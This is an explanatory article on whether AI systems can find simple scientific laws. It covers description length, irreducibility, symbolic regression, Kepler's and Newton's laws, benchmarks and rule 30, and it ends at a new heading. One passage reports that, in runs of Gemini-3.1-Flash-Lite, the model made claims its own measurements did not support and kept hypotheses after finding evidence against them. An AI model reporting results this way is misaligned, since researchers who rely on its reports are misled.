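# AI-driven scientific discovery where a simple underlying law may or may not exist

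## What a simple law is and how AI systems look for one

AI-driven scientific discovery uses search programs and machine learning to find regularities in nature, predict outcomes, or propose and test explanations. BACON, a program from the 1970s and 1980s, searched for simple numerical laws relating two variables, as Jedlička recounts in *Quo Vadis?* (2026). Neural networks now predict the weather and the shapes of proteins, and language models draft hypotheses and run experiments to test them.

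A simple law is a rule that is far shorter than the observations it accounts for and that also holds for cases not used to find it. How far AI systems can get in finding one depends partly on the field. A one-line formula gives the time a stone takes to fall from a given height. Nobody has found a comparable formula for the course of a turbulent flow, a tumour or an evolving population, and nobody knows whether one exists. A measure of how short a rule is helps in deciding whether a field has a simple law.

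### Length as a measure of simplicity

Statistics supplies such a measure in the minimum description length principle. Its simplest version, as Grünwald sets it out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, is to pick the hypothesis H that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data D using H. Their sum is the description length. If H assigns probabilities to data, then L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H), so the more likely H makes the data, the fewer bits are needed to state them.

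One of Grünwald's examples is a table of heights and fall times. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that it lists 1,000 drops and each time takes 10 bits, so the times take 10,000 bits in all. (The heights take the same number of bits under every description, so they can be ignored.) Someone who knows the formula for free fall can state it, with its constant, in perhaps 100 bits and then record only the small differences between calculated and measured times. At 2 bits each, these bring the total to 2,100 bits. A polynomial of degree 999 can pass through all 1,000 points exactly, leaving no differences to record, but its 1,000 coefficients at 10 bits each take as many bits as the list. It amounts to the same table in another notation, and it would probably predict the next drop badly. Doubling the table to 2,000 drops would also double the length of the polynomial but leave the formula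 at 100 bits.

The weakness is in L(H), because its value depends on the code used to write hypotheses. For a neural network, someone has to decide how finely to round the weights, which are its adjustable numbers, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that this choice shifts the balance between a model's length and its fit.

Kolmogorov complexity does not need a restricted list of hypotheses. It is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the data and then stops. Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001 2,500 times, so a short loop can print it. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program for it is almost certainly a print command followed by the whole string. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no particular order. A good code can use this imbalance to shorten the string to roughly 7,200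 bits but no further, so the string has an overall regularity but no rule that determines each digit. Changing the programming language alters these lengths by at most a constant, which hardly matters for long data but can matter a great deal for short data. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every data set, so in practice people work with upper bounds. Finding a short program proves that the complexity is low, but failing to find one does not prove that it is high.

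Data can look random and still follow a simple law, as the digits of π do. An ordinary file compressor, which exploits repeated strings and uneven frequencies, can't shrink them below about 3.3 bits per decimal digit, the same limit as for random digits. Yet a program of fixed size can print as many digits as anyone likes by evaluating an infinite series for π. It needs extra bits only to state how many digits to print, about 30 bits for a billion digits. Someone who received a long stretch from the middle of the expansion, with no hint of its origin, would probably mistake it for noise.

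### Four questions with separate answers

People who ask whether a field "has a law" are often asking several questions at once. One is whether a short rule exists at all. Short rules exist for falling stones and for π, but the only one for coin tosses is that heads and tails are equally likely.

Whether anyone can recover the rule depends as much on the available data as on the rule itself. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026), a test collection for programs that search for equations, gives an example in which x² cannot be distinguished from x² + log x using slightly noisy measurements at large values of x. At x = 1,000, the natural logarithm adds about 7 to a million. If the logarithm is the scientifically important term, no program will recover it from those measurements, and researchers would need to measure at small x.

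Then there is the question whether knowledge of the rule gives answers faster than simulation. Newton's law of cooling,

T(t) = T_env + (T₀ − T_env)e^(−kt),

gives the temperature T of a cup of tea at any time t from its starting temperature T₀, the temperature of the room T_env and a cooling rate k. One calculation covers five hours as easily as five minutes. Many rules offer no such jump, and whoever has them must still work through every step.

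Finally, useful prediction may not require knowing the underlying law. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) point out that Mayan astronomers and the makers of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek geared calculator, forecast eclipses accurately without understanding gravity. They see the most successful recent AI systems, which predict well but state no law, as a return to that approach.

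### Noise, chaos and computational irreducibility

A system can look lawless for different reasons. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, in *Three Mechanisms for Randomness*, traces apparent randomness to random input at every step, random starting conditions, or the working of the rule itself.

Noise is random input that keeps arriving from outside the system. It obscures the rule and adds an amount to L(D|H) that no hypothesis can remove. More data help to find the rule, but they do not make the next random input predictable.

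A chaotic system follows a rule with no randomness, but small differences in its starting state grow until they dominate. Wolfram illustrates this with a row of coloured cells that shifts one place to the left at every step, so any fixed position shows colours that started farther and farther to the right. Suppose the colours stand for the binary digits of a measured number. A measurement accurate to one part in a million supplies about 20 digits, so a system that uses up one digit per step is predictable for about 20 steps. Predicting 40 steps requires a measurement accurate to one part in a trillion.

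Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no way of finding its result is much shorter than running every step, even when its rule and starting state are known exactly. His usual example is rule 30, a program that colours rows of cells black or white. In *The Intrinsic Generation of Randomness*, he stresses that its output seems random in many respects, although its rule and starting row are very simple and it has no random input. He suspects that much of the randomness in nature arises in this way. He bases this largely on his experience with simple programs, and applying it to tumours or turbulent water is a large extrapolation.

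These obstacles need different remedies. A denser network of weather stations helps against chaos but not against irreducibility, where only more computing helps. The term "irreducible complexity" has two meanings here, both unrelated to the argument against evolution of the same name. It can mean that a system has no much shorter description, as with the coin tosses, or that no method can predict its behaviour much faster than step-by-step simulation. Rule 30 seems to be irreducible only in the second sense, since its output, like the digits of π, has a very short description.

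### Three kinds of system, and what checks them

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that predicts one column of a data table from the others, using building blocks such as +, ×, log and sin. The program combines these blocks into candidate formulas, fits their constants and scores each one for accuracy, with a penalty for length. The number of candidates grows at least exponentially with the number of operators, so most programs restrict the search. SINDy, for instance, starts from a fixed library of possible terms and applies a penalty that sets most of their coefficients to zero. As Kahlmeyer and colleagues observe, such a method can recover only formulas that its library covers. Users often receive several formulas, from short and rough to long and accurate, and have to choose one, though the true formula may not be among them. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025)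 describes a benchmark track with accepted scientific equations as targets, in which only one program recovered a first-principles equation, Leavitt's relation between the brightness of certain stars and the period of their pulsation.

A verifier is whatever settles whether a candidate is right. For symbolic regression, the verifier is new data, preferably from outside the range the program was trained on. Kahlmeyer and colleagues fitted a polynomial to the first 35 minutes of a cooling curve. It matched those minutes very well, but after that it predicted temperatures below that of the room. The formula from PySR, a leading symbolic regression program, predicted the later temperatures much better, though data from the first 35 minutes alone would hardly have shown a difference between the two.

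A learned predictor is a neural network trained on many cases with known outcomes to predict the outcome of a new case. It stores what it has learned in its weights and does not produce a formula. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 known protein structures and produces a plausible shape for an unfamiliar protein within a few seconds. DeepMind's GraphCast does similar work on weather data. The verifier is a measurement not used in training, such as a protein structure determined in the laboratory or the weather observed on the forecast day.

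Learned predictors can also fail outside the training range. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram trained small networks on part of a sine curve, which could describe the motion of a weight on a spring. The networks reproduced that part but failed to predict how the curve continued, and their errors varied with the activation function, the simple curve from which a network builds its output. Larger networks did somewhat better but did not solve the problem. Wolfram acknowledges that training on whole families of curves would fix this failure, so his experiment is stronger evidence about narrow training than about neural networks in general.

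Research agents are language models that propose hypotheses, run code or experiments and revise their proposals. They are given a goal in ordinary language, along with data, tools or access to a laboratory, and produce hypotheses, results and often a finished manuscript. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, require that the system, rather than a person, choose the next action in at least one stage of the research. Jedlička's examples include Co-Scientist, from Google, and Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse. A research agent can use symbolic regression as one of its modules.

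The way to verify an agent's work depends on the subject. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean tests every step mechanically. Code can be run against tests, and claims in chemistry or biology can be tested in the laboratory. Where no such check exists, agents tend to rely on the model's own judgement. The developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, reported that GPT-4, a 2023 model, could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it acted as its own evaluator. Among the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to repeat a run. Nine of the systems ran a closed loop from result to next experiment, but only one of those used an outside check to validate results inside the loop, and it predates language-model agents. The sample is small and centres on research about AI itself,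 so the percentages are at best a rough indication of the state of other sciences.

People usually supply the verifier and much else. In *Artificial intelligence for science*, Battleday and Gershman (2024) call specifying the input, output and scoring rule the "hard problem" of science, and optimising within that specification the "easy problem". Their example is STAHLp, a program that inferred the role of oxygen from two statements about mercury and its oxide. Its makers had picked those statements out of many conflicting eighteenth-century observations. They had also built in a test for unbalanced equations, which assumes the conservation of mass, though many chemists of the period believed that substances could dissipate into nothing. Current agents take over some of this work by choosing their own hypotheses, but in Jedlička's account a person still defines the objective and supervises.

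### What faster discovery would mean

"Speeding discovery" has a different sense for each of the four questions, and so does failure.

| Question | What a gain in speed would be | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Does a short rule exist? | Earlier evidence for or against a law, before anyone pays for a long search | A failed search does not show that there is no rule |
| Can anyone recover it from the available data? | Less time and fewer measurements between raw data and a formula that holds for new cases | Noise, and data from too narrow a range |
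| Does knowing it give answers faster than simulation? | A lower cost for each answer once the rule is known | Computational irreducibility |
| Can useful prediction do without it? | Forecasts or designs good enough to act on, possibly years before an explanation | Chaos, and cases outside the training range |

None of these times can be shorter than the time it takes to verify a result. Checking a proof may take seconds, but a clinical trial takes years, so a program that proposes a thousand drug candidates a day gains little if each one has to go through a trial. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, chooses problems with this in mind. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), he looks for problems with a vast space of combinations, a clear objective to optimise, and either plentiful data or an accurate and efficient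 simulator.

In the same lecture he conjectured that a learning algorithm running on a classical (non-quantum) computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. He reasoned that natural things have survived long processes of selection, which leave a structure to learn. By his 2026 conversation with Manyika, he was saying that "maybe in the limit" most natural systems can be simulated or learned.

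Wolfram expects the opposite for science as a whole. He argues that an AI is itself a computation, so it cannot systematically outrun natural systems whose computations are equally sophisticated. He allows for "pockets" of reducibility, aspects of a system for which shortcuts exist, and thinks AI can help find some of them.

Hassabis and Wolfram differ partly in what they count as success. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis places cellular automata, the family of programs that includes rule 30, "right on the boundary" of what classical systems can model, and suggests that a forward simulation would probably be efficient enough. Wolfram would accept that the simulation works, but he argues that for some of these programs there is no faster method.

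## Planetary motion: a simple law that was there to find

In the 1590s nobody knew whether the planets followed a simple law. The German astronomer Johannes Kepler first looked for one in geometry. Astronomers knew of six planets, with five gaps between their orbits, and there are exactly five Platonic solids (regular solids such as the cube). In 1596 Kepler proposed that these solids, nested inside one another, determine the sizes of the orbits. As the mathematician Terence Tao recounts in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, Copernicus's estimates of the distances seemed to fit the scheme, but the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe's better observations disagreed with it by about 10%, and none of Kepler's adjustments removed the discrepancy.

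### From circles to ellipses

Brahe had used money from the Danish government to turn an island into an observatory, and had recorded the planets on almost every clear night for decades, about ten times more precisely than anyone before him. Kepler needed that precision because the theory he had to improve on was already good. In the second century, Ptolemy had put each planet on a circle centred some way from the Earth and varied the planet's speed so that it would seem to move uniformly from a third point, the equant.

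*Astronomia Ova* (Moore, Smith and Mertens, 2026) explains why this theory lasted 1,400 years. A real orbit is an ellipse, an oval with two foci, with the Sun at one focus. Seen from the empty focus, a planet moves almost uniformly. The ratio of its slowest to its fastest angular speed is 1 − ε², where the eccentricity ε is the distance between the foci divided by the length of the ellipse. Mars has ε = 0.09, so the two speeds differ by 0.8%, and its orbit is 0.4% narrower than it is long. Ptolemy's theory placed Mars within 8 arcminutes of its true position, about a quarter of the Moon's width. Ancient observers could not have noticed this error, but Brahe's measurements were accurate to 1 or 2 arcminutes.

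Mars was also a lucky choice, because the error grows roughly with the square of the eccentricity ε. For an orbit like the Earth's, with ε = 0.017, the error would be less than a third of an arcminute, too small for even Brahe to detect.

Kepler spent five years on models of Mars's orbit. In one, which he called the vicarious hypothesis, he kept the orbit circular but let the equant lie anywhere on the line through the Sun and the circle's centre. Whenever he adjusted the model to give the right direction for Mars, the distance from the Sun came out wrong, and vice versa. He also tried egg-shaped orbits before he settled on the ellipse, which he published in 1609.

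His first law puts each planet on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. By the second, the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The third, which followed ten years later, connects the planets with one another: the square of a planet's period T is proportional to the cube of a, half the length of its orbit. With T in years and a in astronomical units (AU, the Earth's average distance from the Sun), this is simply

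T² = a³

For Mars, a = 1.524 and T = 1.881. The cube of the distance is 3.540 and the square of the period is 3.538.

Some astronomers disliked the second law because finding a planet's position on a given date meant solving an equation by repeated approximation. As Moore and colleagues recount, several astronomers of the mid-1600s kept the ellipse but treated its empty focus as an exact equant, which simplified the calculation but made the results slightly wrong. Kepler's method was still a short cut, since finding a planet's position a century from now takes about as many rounds of approximation as finding its position tomorrow.

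### Newton's derivation

Kepler had no working explanation for his laws. Isaac Newton supplied one in his *Principia* of 1687, where he derived all three from his own laws of motion and a single force. His proofs were geometric, but modern notation is shorter.

If the force on a planet always points towards the Sun, it exerts no torque about the Sun, so h = r² dθ/dt stays constant, where r is the planet's distance from the Sun and θ is its angle around the Sun. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out area at the rate h/2, which is therefore also constant. This is Kepler's second law, and it holds whatever the strength of the force.

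Now let the force weaken with the square of the distance, so that the acceleration is GM/r², with M the mass of the Sun and G a universal constant. Writing u for 1/r turns the equation of motion into

d²u/dθ² + u = GM/h²

and its solution is r = p/(1 + ε cos θ), with p = h²/GM. For ε below 1 this is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, the first law. Its area is πab, where b is half its width, so one circuit takes T = 2πab/h. For any ellipse b² = ap, and substituting this gives

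T² = 4π²a³/GM

The planet's own mass has dropped out, along with the shape of its orbit, so one constant serves every planet.

The inverse-square force can also be derived from the third law. The acceleration on a circular orbit is 4π²r/T², so if T² is proportional to r³, the acceleration is proportional to 1/r². This step requires data from several planets. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares the inverse-square force with one that grows in proportion to distance, like the pull of a spring. If the two forces are equally strong at distance 1, an object circling at that distance moves the same way under both, and no recording of it, however long or exact, can distinguish them. A second object at a different distance is needed. Under the spring-like force, every planet's year would be the same length, but Mars's year is nearly twice as long as Earth's.

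### A formula that failed at Neptune

In the 18th century the German astronomers Johann Titius and Johann Bode published a rule for the distances themselves:

a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

Venus has n = 0, the Earth 1, Mars 2, and so on outwards. Astronomers knew of no planet at n = 3. Then William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781 and Giuseppe Piazzi discovered Ceres, the largest asteroid, in 1801. Both were close to where the rule put them. Neptune, discovered in 1846, was not close to where the rule put it.

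| Body | Distance by Titius-Bode (AU) | Actual distance (AU) | Period by Kepler's third law (years) | Actual period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.387 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.723 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.524 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.54 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
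| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 | 84.1 | 84.0 |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 | 165 | 165 |

Tao stresses how similar the two rules looked at first. Each rested on about six data points, and he thinks Kepler was "quite lucky" that his six led to the right conclusion. Even so, an astronomer in 1780 had several ways to tell the rules apart.

Kepler's third law fit the planets more closely than Titius and Bode's rule did. The rule misses Mars and Saturn by about 5%, while Kepler's own figures satisfied the third law to within about half a percent. Description length allows a rough comparison in bits. On a scale from 0.4 to 10 AU, placing a planet within 5% saves about 5 bits, or 25 for five planets. But the rule needs three constants, an empty place at n = 3 and a special exception for Mercury (n = −1 would put it at 0.55 AU, so the second term has to be set to zero). Stating all of these could easily take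 20 bits. The third law saves about 9 bits per planet and needs few bits beyond those for its exponent.

Jupiter's moons were another test. Europa is 1.59 times as far from Jupiter as Io is, so by the third law its period should be 2.01 times as long, and it is. The Titius-Bode rule can be applied to moons only with new constants, which makes it a new rule.

Newton's theory was eighty years old when Titius proposed his rule for the planets' distances from the Sun. The theory determines how long a planet at a given distance takes to complete an orbit, but it allows planets to orbit at any distance. The actual distances depend on how the solar system formed, so there was no strong reason to expect an exact formula for them.

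Still, the rule passed tests on two bodies that its makers had not used to find it, and holding for new cases is part of the definition of a simple law. Ceres was the weaker test, since asteroids fill a broad belt from about 2.1 to 3.3 AU and one of them was bound to lie near 2.8 AU. Uranus was a fair success. Holding for new cases is good evidence only if there are enough of them and a wrong rule would probably have failed.

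### How a program searches for a formula

BACON, an early discovery program, rediscovered Kepler's third law with three rules of thumb. If two quantities rose together, it computed their ratio. If one rose while the other fell, it computed their product. If a quantity stayed constant, it reported that as a law.

| Planet | a | T | a/T | a²/T | a³/T² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
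| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

Distance (a) and period (T) rise together, so the program forms the ratio a/T. That ratio falls as a rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets a²/T. Because a²/T rises while a/T falls, it multiplies those and gets a³/T², which is constant, so the search ends. It took three steps because people had already chosen the two relevant columns, including the distances that Kepler needed years to obtain, and had removed nearly all the noise.

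Modern symbolic regression works on a larger scale. The program starts with a population of random formulas, each stored as a tree with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. It fits the formulas to the data, scores them and keeps the better ones. It then makes new ones by changing an operator in a formula or swapping branches between two trees. After many rounds, it lists the most accurate formula found at each length.

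For the six planets Kepler knew, the short formula T = 2.8a is far off, making the Earth's year 2.8 years long. The slightly longer T = a√a fits almost perfectly. A degree-five polynomial fits perfectly but gives Uranus a period of roughly minus 600 years. A common way to choose among such formulas is to take the one where the error drops most sharply per added symbol, which here is T = a√a.

Later programs narrowed the search by building in more knowledge. AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, checks whether units of measurement, symmetries or a split into independent parts can simplify the problem before it tries formulas by brute force. It recovered all 100 equations in a set from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software recovered 71. If a program receives a distance a and the quantity GM, units alone give it the third law up to a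 constant, because the only way to combine the two into a time is √(a³/GM). But a researcher who knows to supply GM already knows most of the answer.

SINDy, a method from 2016, fits rates of change as a weighted sum of terms from a library. It drops the terms with small weights and fits again until only a few remain. With a library of ordinary polynomials, it could not find Newton's law of gravitation, because the law needs the term x/r³, which is not a polynomial.

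### Scores on altered laws

Language models are trained on text that includes Kepler's and Newton's laws, so a model that writes down the law of gravitation may have memorized it. Test makers therefore change the laws. LLM-SRBench, which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues released in 2025, rewrites some known equations in unfamiliar forms and adds invented terms to others. The best system at the benchmark's release recovered 31.5% of the formulas, but that system used language models that are now old.

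In NewtonBench, the program has to plan its own measurements. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the benchmark has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, each built by altering a known law while keeping the units consistent. A program might choose two masses and a distance, receive the force, and repeat until it can state the altered law of gravitation. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes the usual measure, symbolic accuracy, in which a language model checks whether the answer has the same form as the hidden law, ignoring the values of constants.

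*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest scores. Yu and colleagues tested three small or mid-sized models, each with several scaffolds, the programs that organise a model's work. Their own scaffold keeps a tree of hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, and has the model propose four new hypotheses at a time and review the whole tree before it answers. With this scaffold, Muse-Glimmer-30B scored 72.1% overall, compared with 66.5% with a plain loop of reasoning and acting. It found 94.4% of the easy laws when they stood alone, but only 16.7% of the hard laws when each was part of a complex system. The other two models, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Gemini-3.7-Flash, scored 60.9% and 53.0%. Yu and colleagues did not test the largest current models, so these results do not show the best score that current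 AI can reach.

In the paper's error analysis, 25% of 243 runs of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite with the plain loop contained claims that the model's own measurements did not support, and in 16% the model kept a hypothesis after identifying evidence against it. The scaffold lowered these figures to 20% and 10%. The share of runs that explored too few ideas fell less, from 17% to 15%.

Models can still propose familiar laws when a test uses altered ones. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a test set in simulated worlds with foreign physics, includes an answer from gpt-oss-120b for a world with extra dimensions. After 16 rounds of experiments, the model proposed ordinary inverse-square attraction with some friction, although the real law behaved differently at other distances. On the same test, the best combination of model and scaffold in Yu and colleagues' comparison passed about 15% of tasks on the first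 attempt.

### A network that predicts orbits

Kepler could predict the planets' motion before anyone understood the force behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and rounded every coordinate to one of 7,000 values. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on these sequences to predict the next position. Its predictions for unseen solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

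They then trained the network further on a small number of examples to give the force on a planet. If it had organised its knowledge around masses, positions and velocities, a few examples should have been enough. Its force predictions were poor. To see what rule they amounted to, Vafa and colleagues ran PySR, the symbolic regression program, on five samples of its output. They allowed addition, multiplication, inverse, sine, cosine and exponentials, so m₁m₂/r² was well within reach. PySR returned these instead:

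| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance r. As a check, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that predicts from the two most similar known cases. PySR recovered Newton's law from its output all five times, so the test could detect the law. It is less clear that the network had learned five strange laws, because PySR would also produce formulas like these from errors with no pattern.

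The force on a planet depends on its mass, but mass had no effect on a planet's path in these simulations, so the network could not have learned the mass from the orbits. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two points with known force from every test orbit in the training data. Only the distance changed along each orbit, and the network still failed. In a smaller trial, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also made mostly poor force predictions, though the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces.

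*Harvard and MIT Study*, a commentary in The Algorithmic Bridge, objects that the network, with 109 million parameters, was about four orders of magnitude smaller than the largest language models, and that a larger one might succeed. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to its design rather than its size. Vafa and colleagues had rounded the coordinates, which turned neighbouring positions into unrelated symbols. The network only partly learned which symbols stood for nearby positions, so it lacked accurate distances and could hardly compute a force that depends on them.

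Liu and colleagues gave their own transformer continuous coordinates and added noise in training to make it more robust. The number of past positions it received then determined what it learned. With 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they could read the force better than the dimensions, with an R² of 0.999 for the force.

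The reason is visible in the approximate rule for a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network that receives only two positions has to compute the acceleration. But the Keplerian network, which receives 100 positions, made better long-range forecasts, so someone who selected networks by accuracy would have picked it.

This repairs part of the failure, but under easier conditions. Every orbit in the simplified dataset had the same central mass, whereas Vafa and colleagues had varied the mass of the star. The choice of two positions also reflects Newton's discovery that a body's current position and velocity determine its later motion. Liu and colleagues found the force because they knew to look for it, and their network never produced an equation, as they acknowledge. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) has the same limitation. Its learned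 frequencies follow Kepler's third law with a fitted exponent of −1.4991 instead of −1.5, but its developers were comparing them with a relation they already knew.

### How much could a better reasoner infer?

A much more capable mind might have needed far less data than Brahe's archive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues this in his 2008 essay "That Alien Message". He imagines a civilisation of very intelligent people who receive a slow sequence of signals from outside their universe and work out the senders' physics from very few of them. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity, among other hypotheses, by the third frame. On this view, human scientists leave most of the information in their data unused.

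The blogger titotal replied in 2023 that a few such frames are compatible with a great many laws, and that laws simpler than general relativity would explain them equally well. A reasoner who prefers short explanations would have no reason to choose general relativity.

Calculation supports titotal's view of what the frames can establish. Over a one-metre fall, gravity strengthens by about three parts in ten million. This moves the apple by less than a thousandth of a millimetre, while a camera with 1,000 rows of pixels across that metre resolves one millimetre. The frames therefore cannot distinguish constant gravity from Newton's law, let alone Newton's from Einstein's. Yuan and Liu's example of a circular orbit shows the same limit even with noiseless data. Their proof covers every possible learner. Within the class of laws they study, a law can be recovered to any desired accuracy if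 and only if, for each pair of different laws, some permitted experiment can tell the two apart.

Yudkowsky's claim was more modest than its reputation, because he spoke of considering a hypothesis, not confirming it. A good list of hypotheses is valuable because it shows which measurement to make next. Knowing the right law also greatly reduces the data required. Piazzi followed Ceres for only six weeks before it disappeared in the Sun's glare, but Carl Friedrich Gauss calculated where it would reappear. *A simple geometric proof of Kepler's first Law* (2026) notes that Gauss could find the orbit of Ceres because he knew Kepler's laws, while Kepler had to find the orbit of Mars without them.

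A brilliant reasoner in Kepler's place might have avoided most of the five years he spent on failed models. If the observations had been ten times coarser, the same reasoner could have listed the ellipse as a possibility but would have had no evidence against Ptolemy's model.

### Cheap hypotheses and slow tests

In the interview, Patel compares Kepler to a language model at high temperature, a setting that makes its output more random. Kepler spent twenty years trying musical harmonies, solids and ovals. Most of these ideas were wrong, but that did no harm because Brahe's data could expose the errors. Millions of AI systems could do the same in every field with comparable data.

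Tao agrees that AI has made it possible to generate ideas with almost no effort, but he thinks this moves the bottleneck to verification. Scientists can debate a single paper and reach agreement within a few years, but they can't do this for a thousand new theories a day, and journals already report floods of AI-generated submissions. He thinks Brahe deserves as much celebration as Kepler.

Patel's view is largely right for orbits. Once Brahe's tables existed, anyone could test a proposed orbit with a few weeks of arithmetic, and a computer can now test millions in a second. But the observations took decades to collect, and no number of extra hypotheses would have replaced them.

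Tao's harder cases are theories that look worse at first. Copernicus's Sun-centred system was simpler than Ptolemy's but less accurate, so a program that ranked theories by their errors would have discarded it. The system also implied that the nearer stars should shift slightly over the year as the Earth moves, but nobody could see any shift. The Greeks had raised the same objection against Aristarchus, who put the Sun at the centre in the third century BC. The stars were too far away for the shift to be visible, and astronomers first measured it in 1838.

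## Cellular automata: simple rules without short cuts

Kepler's laws let us calculate a planet's future position without working through every position in between. Cellular automata are the usual example of systems that seem to have no such short cut. People write their rules, so nobody has to discover them, and there is no noise. The remaining question is whether someone who knows the rule can get its results without running every step.

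### Running rule 30 by hand

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each white (0) or black (1). All the cells change together at every step, and a cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule fixes the result for each of them, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. This is rule 30:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
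|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, 00011110, is the number 30 in binary. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) gives the same rule as a formula, L xor (C or R). The new cell is black if the left cell is black and the other two are white, or if the left cell is white and at least one of the other two is black.

From a single black cell, the first four steps are:

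```
step 0          1
step 1        1 1 1
step 2      1 1 0 0 1
step 3    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
step 4  1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The middle cell of step 3, for instance, is 1 because the three cells above it in step 2 were 100. The centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and nobody has found a pattern in it. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) reports 7 black cells among the column's first 10 and 500,025,038 among its first billion.

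Some rules do have a short cut. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) works through rule 102, which makes a cell black if exactly one of the cell and its right neighbour was black. This amounts to adding the two cells and keeping only whether the sum is odd. After two steps a cell is the sum of its own old value, twice its neighbour's and once the next one's, and the doubled term cancels. Repeating the argument gives, for any power of two,

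a_i(2ⁿ) = a_i(0) ⊕ a_{i+2ⁿ}(0)

where a_i(t) is cell i at step t and ⊕ is this kind of addition. Simulating 1,024 steps to find one cell takes 524,800 cell updates, while the formula takes one addition. The "or" in rule 30 prevents the cancellation, and nobody has found a comparable formula for it.

### Wolfram's argument

In 1981 Wolfram ran all 256 rules on a computer. He expected simple rules to behave simply, but rule 30 did not. He later proposed the Principle of Computational Equivalence, under which every process, natural or artificial, is a computation, and nearly all processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple are equally sophisticated.

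He argues from this principle that AI cannot systematically predict natural systems faster than they evolve. In his view, a turbulent fluid computes its own next state, just as a row of cells does. A predictor would have to be more sophisticated than the system to jump ahead every time, and the principle rules that out.

Wolfram says science works despite irreducibility because an irreducible system always contains infinitely many pockets of reducibility, and scientists have mostly studied those. Planetary motion is one such pocket. In Pioneer Works' *Picture This*, he contrasts it with rule 30, where he expects no formula to give the outcome of a million steps.

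The principle is a conjecture, and academic reviewers harshly criticized *A New Kind of Science*, the 2002 book in which Wolfram set it out. Single Lunch's *Why Stephen Wolfram's research program is a dead end* quotes one of the milder reviews, in which Lawrence Gray says the book illustrates "the pitfalls of trying to dispense with mathematical rigor".

Even if the principle is true, it does not prove that there are no short cuts. Equal sophistication here means that two systems can compute the same things, given enough time and memory, but one may take longer than the other. *Emergent Models* (2026) observes that a system's ability to run any program implies nothing about its efficiency. For example, an automaton set up to add two large numbers might take millions of steps, while anyone who recognises the set-up can add the numbers directly. The lack of a short cut therefore has to be shown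 for each rule and each kind of question.

### What mathematicians have proved

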